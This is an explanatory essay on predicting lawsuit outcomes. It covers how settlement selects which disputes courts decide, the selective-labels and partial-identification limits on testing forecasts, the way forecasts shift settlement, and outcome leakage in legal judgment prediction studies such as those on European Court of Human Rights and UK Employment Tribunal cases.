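|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 45 mph | 50% and 16% | $425,000 | $235,000 | Trial |
| 40 and 35 mph | 2.2% and 0.1% | Below zero | $76,000 | No trial |
| 65 and 60 mph | 99.9% and 98% | $924,000 | $1,055,000 | Settlement |

In every row, the two sides' estimates of the speed differ by 5 mph. When the estimates are near the standard, that difference determines who wins, so the sides' probabilities are 34 points apart. When the estimates are far from the standard, both sides expect the same winner whichever estimate is right, and their probabilities differ by about two points, which is much less than the saving from settling.

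Most close cases still settle in this model, partly because the defendant is the more pessimistic side half of the time, which makes a deal easy. With costs at 15% of the stakes, about 36% of the cases in which the true speed was exactly 50 mph would go to trial, compared with about 12% at 60 mph and 2% at 65 mph. Random errors are enough to produce these trials, even if neither side is overconfident. Partisan bias of the kind that experiments find in law students would widen the gap between the two estimates and lead to more trials.

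One doubtful assumption of the model is that the parties settle whenever there is an amount that both would prefer to a trial. Klerman and Lee point out that people who could both gain from a deal may still fail to agree on how to divide the gain.

### Two predictions that are often confused

The most important conclusion Priest and Klein drew from the model is that disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee call this the Trial Selection Hypothesis, and they find that it holds in nearly every model of litigation and that most of the evidence supports it.

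The more famous conclusion is that plaintiffs will tend to win 50% of trials. The reasoning is that as both sides become better at judging their cases, only disputes very close to the standard are uncertain enough to try. Suppose that drivers were below the 50 mph standard in 90% of all disputes, so that plaintiffs would win only 10% if every dispute were tried. If the parties' errors shrink from 5 mph to 0.1 mph, nearly all trials will concern speeds just above or just below 50. Disputes are about as common just above 50 as just below it, so plaintiffs win about half of the trials.

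The 50% figure is therefore a limit that the win rate approaches as errors in the parties' estimates shrink toward zero. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, gave the first rigorous proof of this, more than thirty years after the original article. They also examined the looser claim that selection moves the win rate closer to 50% than it would be if every case were tried. This always holds when the parties' estimates are very accurate, but only sometimes when they are less accurate.

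Real litigation is probably far from the limit. Priest and Klein thought it was close because only about 1% of US cases reached trial and they counted all the rest as settled. A better estimate is that two-thirds of cases settle, which implies that parties disagree about their chances much more than Priest and Klein supposed. According to Klerman and Lee, the settlement rate in other countries is often 20% or lower.

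Even in the limit, the prediction of a 50% plaintiff win rate requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A surgeon who loses a malpractice trial may lose patients as well as money, so she will pay extra to settle any claim she might lose and will fight the ones she expects to win. Plaintiffs should therefore win fewer than half of these trials. If the plaintiff has more at stake, as a company defending a valuable patent might, the model predicts a plaintiff win rate above 50%.

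### When one side knows more

In the Priest-Klein model, both sides are equally well informed. In a rival group of models, which Lucian Bebchuk and others developed in the 1980s, one side knows something the other doesn't. Suppose half of all defendants know they have an 80% chance of losing at trial, and the other half know they have a 20% chance. The plaintiff can't tell which kind she faces. As before, $1 million is at stake and a trial costs each side $75,000. She makes a single demand, which the defendant can accept or reject.

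A defendant with an 80% chance of losing will pay up to $875,000 to avoid a trial, and one with a 20% chance will pay up to $275,000. If the plaintiff demands $275,000, every defendant accepts. If she demands $875,000, half of them accept and she goes to trial against the rest, where she expects to net $125,000 per case after costs. The higher demand brings her $500,000 on average, so she makes it. The cases she has an 80% chance of winning therefore settle, and only those with a 20% chance go to trial. She would have won half of all the cases if every one had been tried.

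Plaintiffs do badly at trial in this example because the defendants know more and use that knowledge to choose which cases to fight. If the plaintiffs are better informed and the defendants make the offers, plaintiffs win 80% of trials with the same numbers. Keith Hylton showed that the better-informed side generally wins more often in models of this kind.

Nothing in these models pulls the win rate toward 50%. The 20% trial win rate came directly from the invented chances of the stronger defendants, and different chances would have produced a different rate. More generally, Shavell (1996) proved in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* that plaintiffs can win at trial with any probability, and that any win rate at trial is compatible with any win rate the settled cases would have had if tried. A forecaster who knows only that plaintiffs won 30% of decided cases therefore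 can't work out how the settled ones would have gone.

In the Priest-Klein model, courts mostly decide disputes that could have gone either way, whereas in the private-information account they mostly decide disputes that the better-informed side had good reason to think it would win. Decided cases are unrepresentative under both accounts, but a base rate taken from them would be wrong in a different way under each.

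### Evidence from claims that settled

The most direct test is to compare the strength of settled and tried cases. This is difficult, because a settlement usually leaves no public record of who was right. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, got around the problem by using the private files of five US malpractice insurers. They had trained physicians review 1,452 closed claims, whether settled, dropped or tried, and judge whether a medical error had caused the patient's injury. In 1,404 of the claims there was an injury and the reviewers reached a judgment:

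| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 889 | 515 |
| Share that went to a verdict | 10% | 23% |
| Share of verdicts for the plaintiff | 43% | 9% |
| Share paid, if resolved out of court | 77% | 34% |

Claims without an error were more than twice as likely to reach a verdict as those with one. Insurers settled most of the strong claims and let juries decide a disproportionate number of the weak ones, so plaintiffs won only 21% of the verdicts. If every claim had gone to trial and plaintiffs had won at the rates in the table, they would have won about 30%. That figure may be too low, because the claims with the clearest errors were the most likely to end in payment. Insurers paid 84% of the claims in which the reviewers were virtually certain of an error, but 61% of those they considered a close call that leaned toward error.

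The comparison may exaggerate the difference between settled and tried claims, because the reviewers could see how each claim had ended and may have been more inclined to find an error if there had been a payment. They also judged medical error, which is not the same as legal negligence. When a second physician reviewed a tenth of the files, agreement about whether an error had occurred was good but far from complete (a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

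The low win rate at trial fits more than one explanation of why the weak claims reached juries. Doctors usually know more than patients about what happened in the operating room, as the private-information models require. They also have reputations to protect, which would produce the same pattern in the Priest-Klein model. Juries may also be hard on injured patients. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007), a later analysis of the same claims, found that going to a verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid.

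Private criminal prosecutions in 13th-century England allow a similar comparison, because for a time judges took jury verdicts even after the parties had settled. Klerman (2012) studied these cases in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*. In a later essay, Klerman and Lee report guilty rates of 82% in litigated cases and 37% in settled ones. The difference is large, but the two figures are probably reversed, since Klerman and Lee describe prosecutors' win rate at trial as low in the same essay and say in another paper that strong cases tended to settle.

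### The New York cases that suggest no selection

In one large study of injury and property-damage claims in New York City, by contrast, courts decided only 1.3% of cases, while about 84% settled and 13% were abandoned. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential reports on 292,689 cases in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013. The city's courts require lawyers who work for a share of the recovery to file these reports, which state how each claim ended and how much the defendant paid.

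Plaintiffs won 29% of the decided cases. Counting the losses as zero, the average judgment was $92,534, almost the same as the average settlement of $89,168. The two distributions also look alike once each judgment is multiplied by the 29% chance of winning it. In a companion paper, Helland, Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee suggest there may be little or no selection. In their model, the two sides agree on the chance of winning but misjudge the likely award by some percentage. Large and small claims are then equally likely to produce a disagreement big enough to cause a trial, so the tried cases are a fair sample.

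This is weaker evidence against selection than it first appears, because the study compares amounts of money, which can match even when the chances of winning differ. A settled claim with a 60% chance of winning $150,000 is worth $90,000. A tried claim with a 29% chance of winning $315,000, roughly the average award among the winners in New York, is worth about $91,000. If the settled and tried cases differed in this way, the averages would look just as they do, but a forecaster who applied the 29% win rate to the settled cases would badly underestimate their chances of winning.

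The averages are also imprecise because a few enormous awards have a large effect on them. The 3,849 judgments vary so widely that the data are consistent with a true difference of about $20,000 in either direction. The comparison also leaves out abandoned claims, many of which were probably weak. And Helland and colleagues show that the older models can produce the same five facts about the New York data under different assumptions, for instance that high-value claims settle more often but defendants bargain better. Their finding is a good reason not to assume that settled claims are worth more than tried ones, but it doesn't show who would have won the settled claims at trial.

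### Evidence from win rates

Most researchers have had no data on settled cases, so they have relied on win rates. Many checked whether plaintiffs won half of their trials, and nearly all found that plaintiffs did not. That result is weak evidence against the Priest-Klein model, because the model predicts a 50% win rate only when trials are rare and the stakes are equal for both sides.

A better test is whether win rates move toward 50% as trials become rarer. *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) compared types of case and judges. Where only about 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of those trials. Where trials were more common, win rates were far from 50%. Waldfogel's estimates also suggest that plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property-rights cases, defendants have more at stake in injury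 cases, and injury cases are the hardest to predict.

If private information caused most trials, the win rate should move toward 0% or 100% as trials become rarer, because the informed side would fight only when it expected to win. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, found one-sided win rates in cases that courts decided before trial, but not in cases that went to trial. He argues that private information matters early in a lawsuit, and that early rulings and settlements then remove both the likely winners and the likely losers, leaving the uncertain cases for trial. US court rules that require each side to hand over its evidence should also reduce private information as a case goes on. A win rate that combines early rulings with trial verdicts may therefore be a poor base rate for either.

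The same tendency toward 50% appears in Taiwan's very different court system, where fewer than 25% of cases settle and the parties have no broad right to each other's evidence. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard, 2018) examined about half a million observations from Taiwan. Private information should have been most likely to dominate there, yet the results favored the Priest-Klein prediction over models in which only one side has private information. Chang and Hubbard call the evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

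The evidence on unequal stakes is thinner. Daniel Kessler and colleagues found that plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8% lower when defendants had more to lose, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Gelbach (2016) showed that a generalized version of the Priest-Klein model can produce any win rate, and Shavell had already shown the same for private information, so a win rate alone cannot prove either account right.

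Win rates still carry some information about the quality of cases. Priest and Klein believed that selection would hide changes in the law or in the quality of cases, since the parties would adjust their settlements and the win rate would stay the same. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested this with employment discrimination suits. They reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble finding new work and so sue on weaker claims. Plaintiffs did win less often during recessions, which suggests that settlement only partly hides changes in the quality of cases.

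### The falling federal win rate

The base rate of plaintiff wins can change substantially within a decade. Lahav and Siegelman calculated the share of court-decided federal civil cases that plaintiffs won from 1980 to mid-2017. The share was almost 70% in the third quarter of 1985, fell almost continuously to about 30% over the next ten years, and stayed near that level, with larger swings, for the following two decades.

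A forecaster who had learned the 1985 rate and still gave every plaintiff a 70% chance in 1995 would have had an expected calibration error of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.37. Forecasting the new rate would have given a Brier score of 0.21, and forecasting 50% every time, 0.25.

Changes in the mix of cases account for perhaps 60% of the fall, because types of suit that plaintiffs seldom win became a larger share of the docket. A forecaster could have avoided that part of the error by keeping a separate base rate for each type of case. Lahav and Siegelman put the rest at 14 percentage points, which is harder to deal with. They considered whether plaintiffs had filed weaker suits, defendants had fought harder, or judges or procedures had become less favorable to plaintiffs, but none of the obvious explanations fit the data well.

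Selection partly explains why the cause is so hard to find. If judges become less favorable to plaintiffs and everyone knows it, some people with weak claims will stop suing and others will settle for less. The remaining cases may be strong enough to keep the win rate steady, even though a plaintiff's odds in any particular kind of dispute have worsened.

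## What a test on decided cases cannot show

The file on a settled case may show that the defendant paid $90,000, but it can't show whether a judge would have ordered him to pay anything. A test of forecasts about who wins therefore has to leave that case out.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, used to train a model and to score its forecasts. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. Medical researchers have long known a version of the problem as "verification bias", according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks and related emergencies. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, so a study of those patients can misjudge how well a prediction works for everyone. In litigation, the parties decide whether a case gets a label,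 and they often know a good deal about who would win.

### A perfect score and a wrong answer

Suppose that 1,000 disputes look identical in the court records. In half of them the plaintiff has strong evidence that the records don't show, and she would win 90% of the time if a court decided. In the other half she would win 30% of the time. If courts decided all 1,000, plaintiffs would win 60%. But 80% of the strong disputes settle and only 40% of the weak ones, much as malpractice insurers settled most of the claims with a clear medical error. (The numbers are invented.)

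| | Strong | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Settled | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Decided | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Plaintiff wins in decided cases | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Win rate in decided cases | 90% | 30% | 45% |
| Wins the settled disputes would have produced | 360 | 60 | 420 |

A model given only the records can't separate the strong disputes from the weak ones, so it gives them all the same probability. If it is trained on the decided cases, that probability will be 45%. It is then perfectly calibrated on those cases, with an ECE of zero. But for a client who asks what a court would do with her dispute, the right probability is 60%, so the forecast is 15 points too low. For the disputes that settled, it is 25 points too low, since plaintiffs would have won 70% of them.

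The test also gives the right answer a worse score. A rival model that gave every client 60% would have an ECE of 0.15 on the decided cases and a Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the first model. A developer who chose the model with the better scores would pick the wrong one for this client. Collecting more cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only show more precisely that plaintiffs win 45% of the decided ones.

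### What the data alone allow

Nobody can calculate the win rate over all disputes from the decided ones, and Klerman and Lee give this as a reason why some of Priest and Klein's predictions are so hard to test. The data do set limits, however. Let w be the plaintiffs' win rate in decided cases, s the share of disputes that settle, and u the share of settled disputes that plaintiffs would have won. Then

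Win rate over all disputes = w(1 − s) + u × s

The records give w and s but not u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate is w(1 − s) if plaintiffs would have lost every settled dispute, and w(1 − s) + s if they would have won every one. In the example, these limits are 0.45 × 0.4 = 18% and 18% + 60% = 78%. The gap between them is always s, the settled share, however many cases the researcher collects.

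Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data restrict a quantity to a range without fixing its value. For real samples the range can be very wide. The table applies the formula to three studies from earlier sections and treats every case without a win or loss in court as settled, including claims that the plaintiff dropped:

| Sample | Share decided | Plaintiffs' win rate in decided cases | Possible win rate over all cases |
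|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 45% | 18% to 78% |
| Civil cases in 12 states (Lera and colleagues) | 66% | 33% | 22% to 56% |
| Malpractice claims (Studdert and colleagues) | 15% | 21% | 3% to 88% |
| New York City injury and property claims (Helland and colleagues) | 1.3% | 29% | 0.4% to 99% |

The range for the 12 states is the narrowest partly because Lera and colleagues count dismissals as losses, although some may have followed a private payment. A client can learn almost nothing about the chances of a typical claim from the New York rulings alone.

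The same calculation works for calibration. If the question concerns all disputes, each point on a reliability diagram becomes a vertical bar whose length is the share of cases in that forecast group that settled. The data prove a forecast wrong only if it lies outside its bar. In the example, a forecast of 85% would certainly be too high, but 20%, 45% and 60% are all possible. The model that gives everyone 45% could be exactly right or as much as 33 points off.

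A researcher must add assumptions to get a single number. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two. The first is that outcomes are "missing at random" given the recorded facts. For lawsuits, this would mean that among disputes with the same record, plaintiffs would have won the settled ones as often as they won the decided ones. The second is overlap, meaning that courts decide at least some disputes of every recorded kind.

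The first assumption is hard to believe in litigation, because the parties know about witnesses and documents that never appear on a docket. Researchers cannot adjust for information they don't observe, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out.

A common way to handle missing outcomes is to fill them in with a model's own estimates. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a version called "reject inference by extrapolation". In the worked example, this method would give every settled dispute a 45% chance of a win and then produce an overall win rate of 45%. It works if outcomes are missing at random, but its results look just as consistent if they aren't.

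### What would narrow the range

The least restrictive extra assumption concerns only the direction of selection. If the settled disputes were at least as strong for plaintiffs as the decided ones, u is at least 45%, and the range in the example shrinks from 18–78% to 45–78%. The malpractice study supports this assumption for malpractice claims. The assumption could be badly wrong for other kinds of claim, because in models where plaintiffs hold the private information, they settle their weaker claims and take the stronger ones to trial.

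Expert review can narrow the range further. If neutral lawyers read the settled files and concluded that plaintiffs would have won between 60% and 80% of them, the overall win rate would lie between 54% and 66%. In the malpractice study, the physicians' reviews reduced the range of 3% to 88% to an estimate of about 30%, but this required reading more than 1,400 confidential files. The estimate also assumes that juries would have treated settled claims like tried claims that had received the same judgment from reviewers.

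Researchers can check reviewers by giving them decided files with the results removed and comparing their forecasts with the rulings. This is worth doing because litigators predict their own cases poorly. But it tests reviewers only on disputes that the parties chose to fight, so they could forecast those well and still misjudge cases that settled.

Agreement among reviewers does not prove that they are accurate either. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) examines a method that uses expert agreement to supplement recorded outcomes. One of its examples is a child-abuse hotline, where the outcome of a call is known only if a worker follows it up. In simulations that varied how far the experts shared a bias, the method performed best in every case except its known failure mode. Reviewers of legal files could also share a bias, such as overestimating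 how generous local juries are.

Many courts assign judges to cases at random, and some judges push harder for settlement than others. Using these differences to test forecasts avoids relying on opinion. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes earlier work by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and their colleagues that uses such differences between human decision-makers to evaluate algorithms.

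Suppose the 1,000 disputes in the example went to a judge who presses the parties to settle, and another 1,000 with the same mix went to a judge who leaves them alone. Only 30% of the strong disputes and 10% of the weak ones settle before the second judge. She decides the other 800, and plaintiffs win 450 of them. If all 1,000 had been decided, plaintiffs would have won between 45% and 65%, depending on how the 200 settled disputes would have come out. Because the disputes were assigned to the two judges at random, the same range applies to the first judge's disputes.

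The hands-off judge decided 400 more cases than her colleague, and plaintiffs won 270 more cases before her. If pressure to settle never prevents a settlement, plaintiffs would have won 68% of the disputes that settled because of it, compared with 45% of the cases her colleague decided.

This method assumes that both judges would rule the same way on the same dispute. But a judge who pushes for settlement may also be tougher on plaintiffs, and lawyers know the judges' reputations when they negotiate. The range also can't be narrower than the share of cases that settle before the judge who pushes least for settlement. The large differences in settlement rates between federal districts can't be used instead, because disputes aren't assigned to districts at random.

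Settlement amounts seem to offer a more direct route, since parties should pay more for stronger claims. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, uses a standard model in which the two sides agree on the chance of a win and share the savings from avoiding a trial equally. If p is that chance, J the possible judgment, and c_P and c_D the plaintiff's and defendant's trial costs, the settlement is

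t = pJ + ½(c_D − c_P)

With $1 million at stake and equal costs, a settlement of $600,000 implies a 60% chance of a win. But a researcher who knows only the amount can easily misjudge that chance. If a trial would cost the defendant $100,000 more than the plaintiff, the same 60% claim settles for $650,000. If the two sides disagree about the odds, the formula uses the average of their estimates. So with equal costs, a plaintiff who puts her chance of winning at 70% and a defendant who puts it at 60% will also settle for $650,000, even if the true chance is 50%. The amount therefore reflects what the parties believed, and the evidence on lawyers gives little reason to assume their beliefs are accurate.

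Doubts about payment also lower settlements. *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports that more than half of the workers who won a judgment in Mexico City's labor court recovered nothing. Leaving costs aside, an 80% chance of winning and a 50% chance of then collecting are together worth the same as a 40% chance of winning a sum that the defendant is sure to pay. Applying the formula also requires the amount at stake, which was uncertain even in the detailed New York data.

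### Which forecasts a client needs

Three different questions have come up in the example, and outcomes can check the answers to two of them:

| Question | Answer in the example | Can outcomes check it? |
|---|---|---|
| How will this case end? | 60% settlement, 18% win, 22% loss | Yes, in every finished case |
| Who wins, given that a court decides? | Plaintiff, 45% | Yes, in decided cases |
| Who would win if a court decided this dispute? | Plaintiff, 60% | No, if the case settles |

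An answer to the middle question is a conditional forecast, because it applies only if the case reaches a decision. An answer to the last question is a counterfactual forecast, because for most disputes it concerns something that never happens. Descriptions of commercial products can fail to distinguish the two. *Conflict Analytics*, for instance, describes tools from companies such as Lex Machina and Blue J as giving "the odds of winning a case", without specifying which cases.

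Some clients don't need the counterfactual answer, so the missing-label problem doesn't affect them. An insurer setting reserves for a thousand claims needs to know how many will settle, how many will end in a judgment, and what each will cost, all of which it can check against its own records. A court planning its calendar needs only the share of cases that will require a hearing. Even a plaintiff can rely on the conditional forecast once talks have failed for good, if she knows nothing about her case beyond the record. Failed talks make it more likely that her case is weak, and the 45% forecast already reflects this.

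The reply fails for a client who is deciding whether to settle, which is probably when a forecast matters most. Suppose the plaintiff in the example has $1 million at stake, a trial would cost her $75,000, and the defendant offers $450,000. If her chance of winning is 45%, a trial is worth $375,000 to her and she should accept. If it is 60%, a trial is worth $525,000, and accepting would leave her $75,000 worse off on average. The 45% comes from plaintiffs whose negotiations broke down for reasons connected with the strength of their cases, so it doesn't show how often typical plaintiffs would win if they turned down their offers.

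Even 60% may be the wrong figure for her. The offer is evidence about the strength of her case, because a defendant who knows his own case is good is unlikely to offer $450,000. Refusing may also bring a better offer instead of a trial. To advise her from data alone, a forecaster would need to know how similar cases ended after plaintiffs refused similar offers, and court records rarely show offers.

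Sadka and colleagues' experiment in the Mexican labor court shows how easily a conditional forecast can come to be used this way. They built a calculator from thousands of finished lawsuits by dismissed workers and gave its forecasts to randomly chosen litigants. In the second phase, the calculator showed workers an expected settlement and, as the alternative, the chance of collecting nothing if a judge ruled, which was based on cases that judges had decided. Workers in the historical records collected something after only 24% of judgments, so the alternative looked bleak.

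Such rulings were also scarce. Judges had decided only 55 of the 2,158 finished lawsuits in the first-phase data, so the researchers added 241 older decided cases. They told the parties that the forecasts were averages from finished cases. They also compared 956 unfinished lawsuits with the finished ones and found them very similar in their recorded features. But this check could not detect differences in unrecorded features, and it did not compare settled cases with decided ones.

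### When the parties see the forecast

A litigation forecast can change which disputes a court decides. In the first phase of the Mexican experiment, 6% of cases settled on the day of the hearing without a forecast and about 11% with one. In the second phase the rate rose from about 16% to 20%, an increase that could more easily be due to chance. A leaflet that advertised the court's mediators but contained no forecast had no effect, which suggests that the forecast's numbers mattered.

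About three and a half years later, the cases from both phases had ended as follows:

| | No forecast (646 cases) | Forecast (1,077 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Worker lost in court | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Worker won in court | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Expired or dropped | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

Sadka and colleagues conclude that the additional settlements came almost entirely from cases that workers would have lost. If so, the forecasts removed weak cases from those that courts decided. Workers' win rate in court rose from about 19% to 23%, but a rise that small could be due to chance.

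The table probably overstates the long-term effect. About half of the cases in the first phase received a forecast, compared with 70% in the second, when every case was at its first hearing and so more likely to settle. The forecast column therefore contains a larger share of cases that were more likely to settle anyway. After the researchers adjusted for the division of the court, the long-term settlement rate was about nine points higher with a forecast if the worker had attended the hearing, and about two points lower if she had not. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Workers attended only 18% of the hearings, so the average effect was close to zero. Lawyers apparently did not pass the forecasts on to absent clients.

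Forecasts also change beliefs less than a simple theory would predict. In the third phase, workers who had not yet filed a case put their chance of winning at 89% on average. After seeing the calculator's results, they lowered it by only six points.

The effect could be much larger if both sides trusted the forecasts. Gans considers the extreme case of an AI system that predicts trial results perfectly. If one side buys the prediction, it will reveal good news, and the other side will infer bad news from its silence. Both sides then know who would win, so they settle or the plaintiff gives up. This happens even where they would otherwise have disagreed too much to settle, so no trials take place and there are no new rulings to test the system against.

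An imperfect forecast could have a milder version of the same effect, making decided cases harder to predict. Suppose a calibrated model gives plaintiffs a 90% chance in 400 disputes, 10% in another 400, and 50% in 200. Before anyone sees the forecasts, half of each group settles. The model picks the winner in 82% of the 500 decided cases, counting toss-ups as half right. Once both sides see the forecasts, 90% of the clear disputes settle, but still only half of the uncertain ones. Courts now decide 180 cases, and the model's accuracy falls to 68%, while its Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.18. The model is as well calibrated as before, and its scores are worse only because the parties used its forecasts to settle more of the clear disputes.

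Calibration can also suffer when the records hide differences between disputes. In the earlier example, the model gives the plaintiff a 45% chance of winning in each of 1,000 disputes. If plaintiffs believe this forecast but defendants know how strong the evidence is, plaintiffs with strong evidence will accept less than before, so more of them will settle. Plaintiffs with weak evidence will hold out for more, so fewer of them will settle. If 90% of the strong disputes and 30% of the weak ones settle, courts still decide 400 cases, but plaintiffs win only 150, or 37.5%, so the 45% forecast is now too high for the decided cases. Retraining the model on these cases would restore its perfect score, but its forecast would then be 22.5 points too low for a client asking what a court would do.

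Forecasts of settlement amounts may have the opposite problem and look better than they are. Eidenmüller (2024) argues in *Game Over* that AI could make it normal for parties to agree quickly in the middle of a visible bargaining range, although skilled negotiators will shift the range. If parties settle near the figure a model gives them, the settlements will match the model even when the figure is a poor guide to what a court would award. Researchers could not then use those amounts as independent evidence of who would have won. In Mexico this effect was small. Among settled cases, 29% of those with a forecast ended within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those without one.

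Forecasts can also keep disputes out of court records. HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice* describes machines outside Chinese courts that use earlier judgments to estimate people's chances before they sue, which encourages them to settle. Lawyers could use similar tools to decide which clients to accept. If a model gives a new kind of claim a 5% chance and lawyers turn it away, no court will rule on it. The true win rate for such claims could then be anything from 0% to 100%, and no test on decided cases can show that the 5% was wrong.

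David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach warn that prediction could make it harder for the law to adapt. Courts develop the law by ruling on unfamiliar disputes, and a model trained on past rulings may discourage people from bringing them. The law would then become endogenous, meaning that old rulings determine which disputes can produce new ones. A model could appear well calibrated because the cases most likely to prove it wrong never reached a judge.

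Judges may also consult forecasts. Niblett (2025), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, lists higher settlement rates among the likely benefits of prediction for the parties, but considers it underexplored how judges' use of AI affects legal outcomes. If judges lean toward the predicted result, forecasts will come true more often, and the model will appear to have improved on an ordinary calibration test.

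A developer can measure these effects by withholding forecasts from a randomly chosen group of cases, as Sadka and colleagues did. If the model is calibrated in that group but not in the cases where people saw its forecasts, the forecasts have probably changed which disputes get decided. But some litigants would have to negotiate without a forecast that might have helped them.

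## Leaked outcomes, small samples and changing courts

A calibration test can mislead even a client who cares only about cases that courts decide. The text the model reads may reveal the ruling, the sample may be too small to show an error, or the court may change after the test.

### Text written after the ruling

Leakage is information in a test that reveals the outcome but that a forecaster would not have had in time. Research on the European Court of Human Rights shows the problem well. The Court hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and it publishes its judgments online in standard sections for the facts, the legal arguments and the ruling.

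In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues used 584 judgments on inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. They removed the rulings and trained a model to infer from the remaining text whether the Court had found a violation. They chose equal numbers of cases with and without violations, so a coin toss would have been right half the time. The model was right 79% of the time on average.

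Aletras and colleagues had no access to the applications and briefs that the parties file, so they used the judgments as a crude substitute. They acknowledged that the Court might word the facts to fit its decision, but thought the danger was limited because the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established and the parties rarely dispute. In 2021, *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, by Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, reported that the text also still included some of the Court's own arguments, with references to the outcome, which made the results too optimistic.

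An earlier model from Medvedeva's group corrected this fault and averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles of the Convention. When the researchers trained it on earlier cases and tested it on later ones, average accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. These figures don't measure calibration. Both groups used support vector machines, which sort cases into classes and don't by themselves give probabilities.

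A court writes up the facts after deciding a case, so they differ from what a litigant knew beforehand, even without references to the outcome. Suppose a dismissed worker has a 90% chance of winning if the tribunal believes her witness and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Before the hearing, the two possibilities are equally likely, so her chance of winning is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%. If the tribunal believes the witness, the judgment will present the witness's account as fact. A model that reads the judgment can give the worker 90% and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have justified 90% before the hearing. A court may also leave out facts that turned out not to matter, so the selection of facts is also a clue to the outcome.

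Medvedeva and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasting, which uses only documents written before the decision, from classifying judgments that a court has already made. Researchers can try both with European Court cases. The court sends about 15% to 20% of applications to the government concerned, with a summary of the events as the applicant describes them and a list of questions. It publishes these "communicated cases", often years before it rules. Medvedeva and colleagues trained one set of models on these documents and another on the facts in the final judgments, using the same cases for both.

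Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) report in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* that the models did worse with the earlier documents. They add that leakage may explain only part of such a drop, because early documents can also lack legitimate information that later affects the ruling. In *JURI SAYS*, Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe a public website that forecasts judgments from communicated cases and shows each forecast beside the Court's eventual decision. Its forecasts have been right about 70% of the time.

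Watson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Medvedeva and McBride, which argues that relatively few studies of "legal judgment prediction" strictly predict future judgments. Even when models are tested on later cases, the text can leak the outcome if it comes from the judgments. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) trained models on European cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on cases from 2017 to 2019. They still call the task retrospective classification, because the Court often finalizes its statement of facts only once it knows the outcome. They also found that larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident.

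When a document is written can matter more than its length or detail. Medvedeva and colleagues describe an experiment by Branting and colleagues, who tried to predict whether a US bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model and falls as the model raises false alarms or misses cases. Models that used the text of the complaints scored at most 0.52. Adding codes that the association's staff had assigned after reading the complaints raised the score to 0.70. A forecaster can legitimately use the codes once they are assigned, but a lawyer who has just learned of a complaint doesn't have them.

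### What the leaked phrases contribute

Watson and colleagues measured leakage directly in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their data cover 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. The models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts written by a language model that had been told to leave out the outcome. Human experts still found language that revealed the outcome in 26% of the test claims.

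The researchers then used a second language model to pick out suspicious phrases among the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best simple model relied on. It marked 200, such as "claimant failed to". They trained and tested the model under different conditions:

| What the model could use | F1 score, averaged over win, loss and other |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 suspicious phrases | 56.1 |
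| All phrases in training, but no suspicious ones in the test | 60.9 |
| No suspicious phrases in training or test | 61.6 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, two employment-law specialists who read the same summaries scored about 51, lower than a model that used only the 200 phrases. But removing the phrases before training lowered the full model's score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage.

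That conclusion depends on whether the 200 phrases were the right ones. When two legal experts independently checked a sample of 30, they agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the language model agreed with one expert on 67% and with the other on 53%. Some phrases may be harmless. "Unauthorised deduction from", for example, may identify a wage claim, which a worker would know before the hearing. Other clues probably remain, because deleting phrases does not restore the facts that the tribunal left out. The experiment shows that a model can do well using only suspicious phrases, but not how well it would forecast from a worker's original claim form.

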